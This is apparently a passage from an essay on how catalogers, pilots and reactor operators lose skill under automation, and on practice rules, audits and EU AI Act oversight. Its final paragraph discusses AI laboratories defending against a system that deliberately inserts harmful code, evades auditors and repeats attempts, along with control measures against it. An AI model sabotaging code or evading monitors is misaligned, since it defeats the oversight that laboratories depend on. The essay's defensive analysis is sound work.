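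Casner and colleagues hadn't tested the same pilots years earlier, so they couldn't measure how much skill each had lost. But they cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, while their memory for procedures and ability to track the plane's position got significantly worse. If catalogers are similar, they will still notice misspellings like "Brethern" long after they have stopped checking whether a book is really about Moravians.

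Hand skills may also decline somewhat without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations and could have missed a modest loss of precision. But the airlines hadn't assigned pilots to routes at random, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

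Pilots also overestimate their own skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic maneuvers without automation. A score of 4 out of 5 met the official standard. The pilots' averages ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, yet 80% had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

### Rules that require practice

American rules for nuclear plants require both practice and testing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, a licensed reactor operator at a power plant must actively do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year. They practice responding to emergencies such as a loss of coolant, and may use a simulator to do so.

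The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in their type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Those made in a sufficiently realistic simulator count. Pilots who miss the requirement must make three more under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot can require extra maneuvers and must certify that the pilot is proficient.

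The landing rule ensures that pilots practice takeoffs and landings, but it doesn't mention automation or ensure that they practice navigating without the computer, one of the skills Casner and colleagues found weakest. A similar rule for catalogers might require ten original records a month, and they could meet it by cataloging only novels, which seldom need much subject analysis.

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had not determined whether airlines were doing so. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but there was no industry-wide analysis to confirm this. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analyzed how much their pilots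 used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Tests didn't necessarily measure manual flying skill. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots turned on the autopilot as soon as they could during tests, to reduce the chance of a mistake. The FAA replied that it had always required manual skills and that a new training rule would add manual flying, including arrivals and departures. The auditors wanted to know how the FAA had decided this would be enough.

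Monitoring can also discourage practice. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. A library that wants catalogers to practice working unaided should therefore not penalize them for the extra mistakes they make when they do.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgeons preserve the skills they need without AI and assess them periodically, as aviation does. This is good advice, as long as hospitals carry out the assessments.

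### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is less specific than the American practice rules. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should keep up their competence when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage if an automated part became unavailable. An organization could therefore assign a well-trained person in the first year and never test that person's unaided skill again. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which a training certificate can't show.

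The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, so they don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so the remaining standards could still require regular unaided tests.

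Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment allowed more time but left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. More tests would add to those demands, but if the law relies on people to catch dangerous errors, it's reasonable to ask for some evidence that they can. A library catalog is unlikely to count as high-risk, so libraries will probably have to set their own standards.

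### Choosing a remedy

The cataloging department could begin by testing reviewers with planted errors. This would show how well they detect a particular kind of mistake, and they could learn from the answers. A test with 100 faulty and 400 correct records would take about 167 hours at OCLC's average of 20 minutes for copying a record, or 17 hours each for ten reviewers. Experts would also need time beforehand to agree on the right answers, and the department would have to keep the planted errors out of the catalog. The test can't measure how well reviewers detect errors that nobody thought to plant, and they may try harder when they know it's a test.

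Auditing random records can uncover unexpected errors, and it measures the quality of the catalog readers use. But it's an inefficient way to measure reviewers' skill. If 2% of records have a wrong heading, an auditor would have to examine about 5,000 records to find 100 errors. The auditor also has to be able to recognize the errors, or the audit will overestimate the catalog's quality.

Neither planted errors nor audits give reviewers much practice unless the department uses them often. The department could also set aside a share of books for catalogers to catalog unaided. If it handles 10,000 books a year and sets aside 5%, this takes about 167 extra hours a year, since original cataloging takes 20 minutes longer per book than copying by OCLC's figures. The pilot studies support regular practice but don't show how much is enough, so the department would have to start with a guess and adjust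 it after each test. Catalogers also have to do this work without seeing the software's suggestions first. The National Library of Medicine's curators review about a third of its new articles, but that isn't unaided work because they start with the software's terms.

Supervised return suits a cataloger who has spent two years managing software or working in another department. The nuclear and airline rules show that it is workable, although nobody seems to have established that 40 hours is the right amount. The airline rule has one advantage, which is that a check pilot must certify the person's proficiency. A library would need a skilled reviser to certify returning catalogers, just as it needs one to train beginners.

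The evidence for simulation training is mixed. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But the Office of Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study which found that pilots' practiced responses to predictable emergencies may not carry over to real flights. Realistic exercises are easier to set up in cataloging because they need only a book and a hidden record. To avoid the predictability problem NASA found, teachers could mix easy and difficult books without telling catalogers which are which.

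The best combination for this department is probably a set share of unaided work and a yearly test with planted errors. The unaided work keeps people in practice, and the test shows whether that practice is enough. Audits would also be useful because they might reveal new kinds of errors to plant.

Keeping a reserve of checking skill can be affordable. In Gan and Gan's simulation, requiring organizations to always have enough skill to detect half of all errors raised costs by about 15% for the one with the best checker and did not raise them for the other two. The organization with the best checker still spent about a third less than the one with the intermediate checker.

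But many organizations don't bear all the harm their errors cause. In the simulation, an organization that bore 30% of the harm kept so little skill that it detected 23% of errors when its intermediate checker failed, compared with 50% for one that bore all of it. A library that contributes a faulty record to WorldCat is in a similar position, since much of the harm falls on other libraries and their readers.

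### When another protection works better

Letting reviewers flag more correct records sometimes takes less work than maintaining a human reserve. After a year without practice, the department's reviewers could still catch 70% of wrong headings if they flagged about 8.5% of correct records instead of 5%. In a batch of 1,000 records, 50 of them faulty, they would flag about 81 correct ones instead of 48. Handling the extra flags would probably take much less work than the training needed for a starting K of 7.9.

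Telling reviewers to be more careful works only if they already find some records more suspicious than others, as the model assumes. They can then lower their standard for flagging a record. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject would mostly flag records that are correct.

The department's K after a year is 1.1 below the target. In the model, a second, independent automated checker could also make up the difference, even if it caught only 28% of the errors by itself. A checker that good should be fairly easy to find, but it has to catch errors that the reviewers miss and keep working when the first checker fails. Another copy of the same software probably wouldn't meet the second condition.

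When the work can wait, delay is often the best choice. If the software breaks down for a week, the library can hold the difficult books until the software is running again, or add brief records and finish them later. Training people for years to cover that week would make little sense. A long breakdown is different because readers would have to wait for books they need. Pilots can't postpone a landing for long, which is a good reason for stricter practice rules in aviation than in libraries.

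AI laboratories may need protection against a system that deliberately inserts harmful code, and even one success could matter. To detect 99% of such attempts without the automated monitor, with a 5% false alarm rate, auditors would need a K of 15.5. That is more than six times the K that the organization with the intermediate checker keeps in Gan and Gan's simulation. Even then, an attacker could try many times or use a kind of error that the auditors hadn't practiced finding. Gan and Gan therefore expect other measures to provide more of the protection. For example, a laboratory can replace a suspicious answer with one from a weaker model that it trusts.
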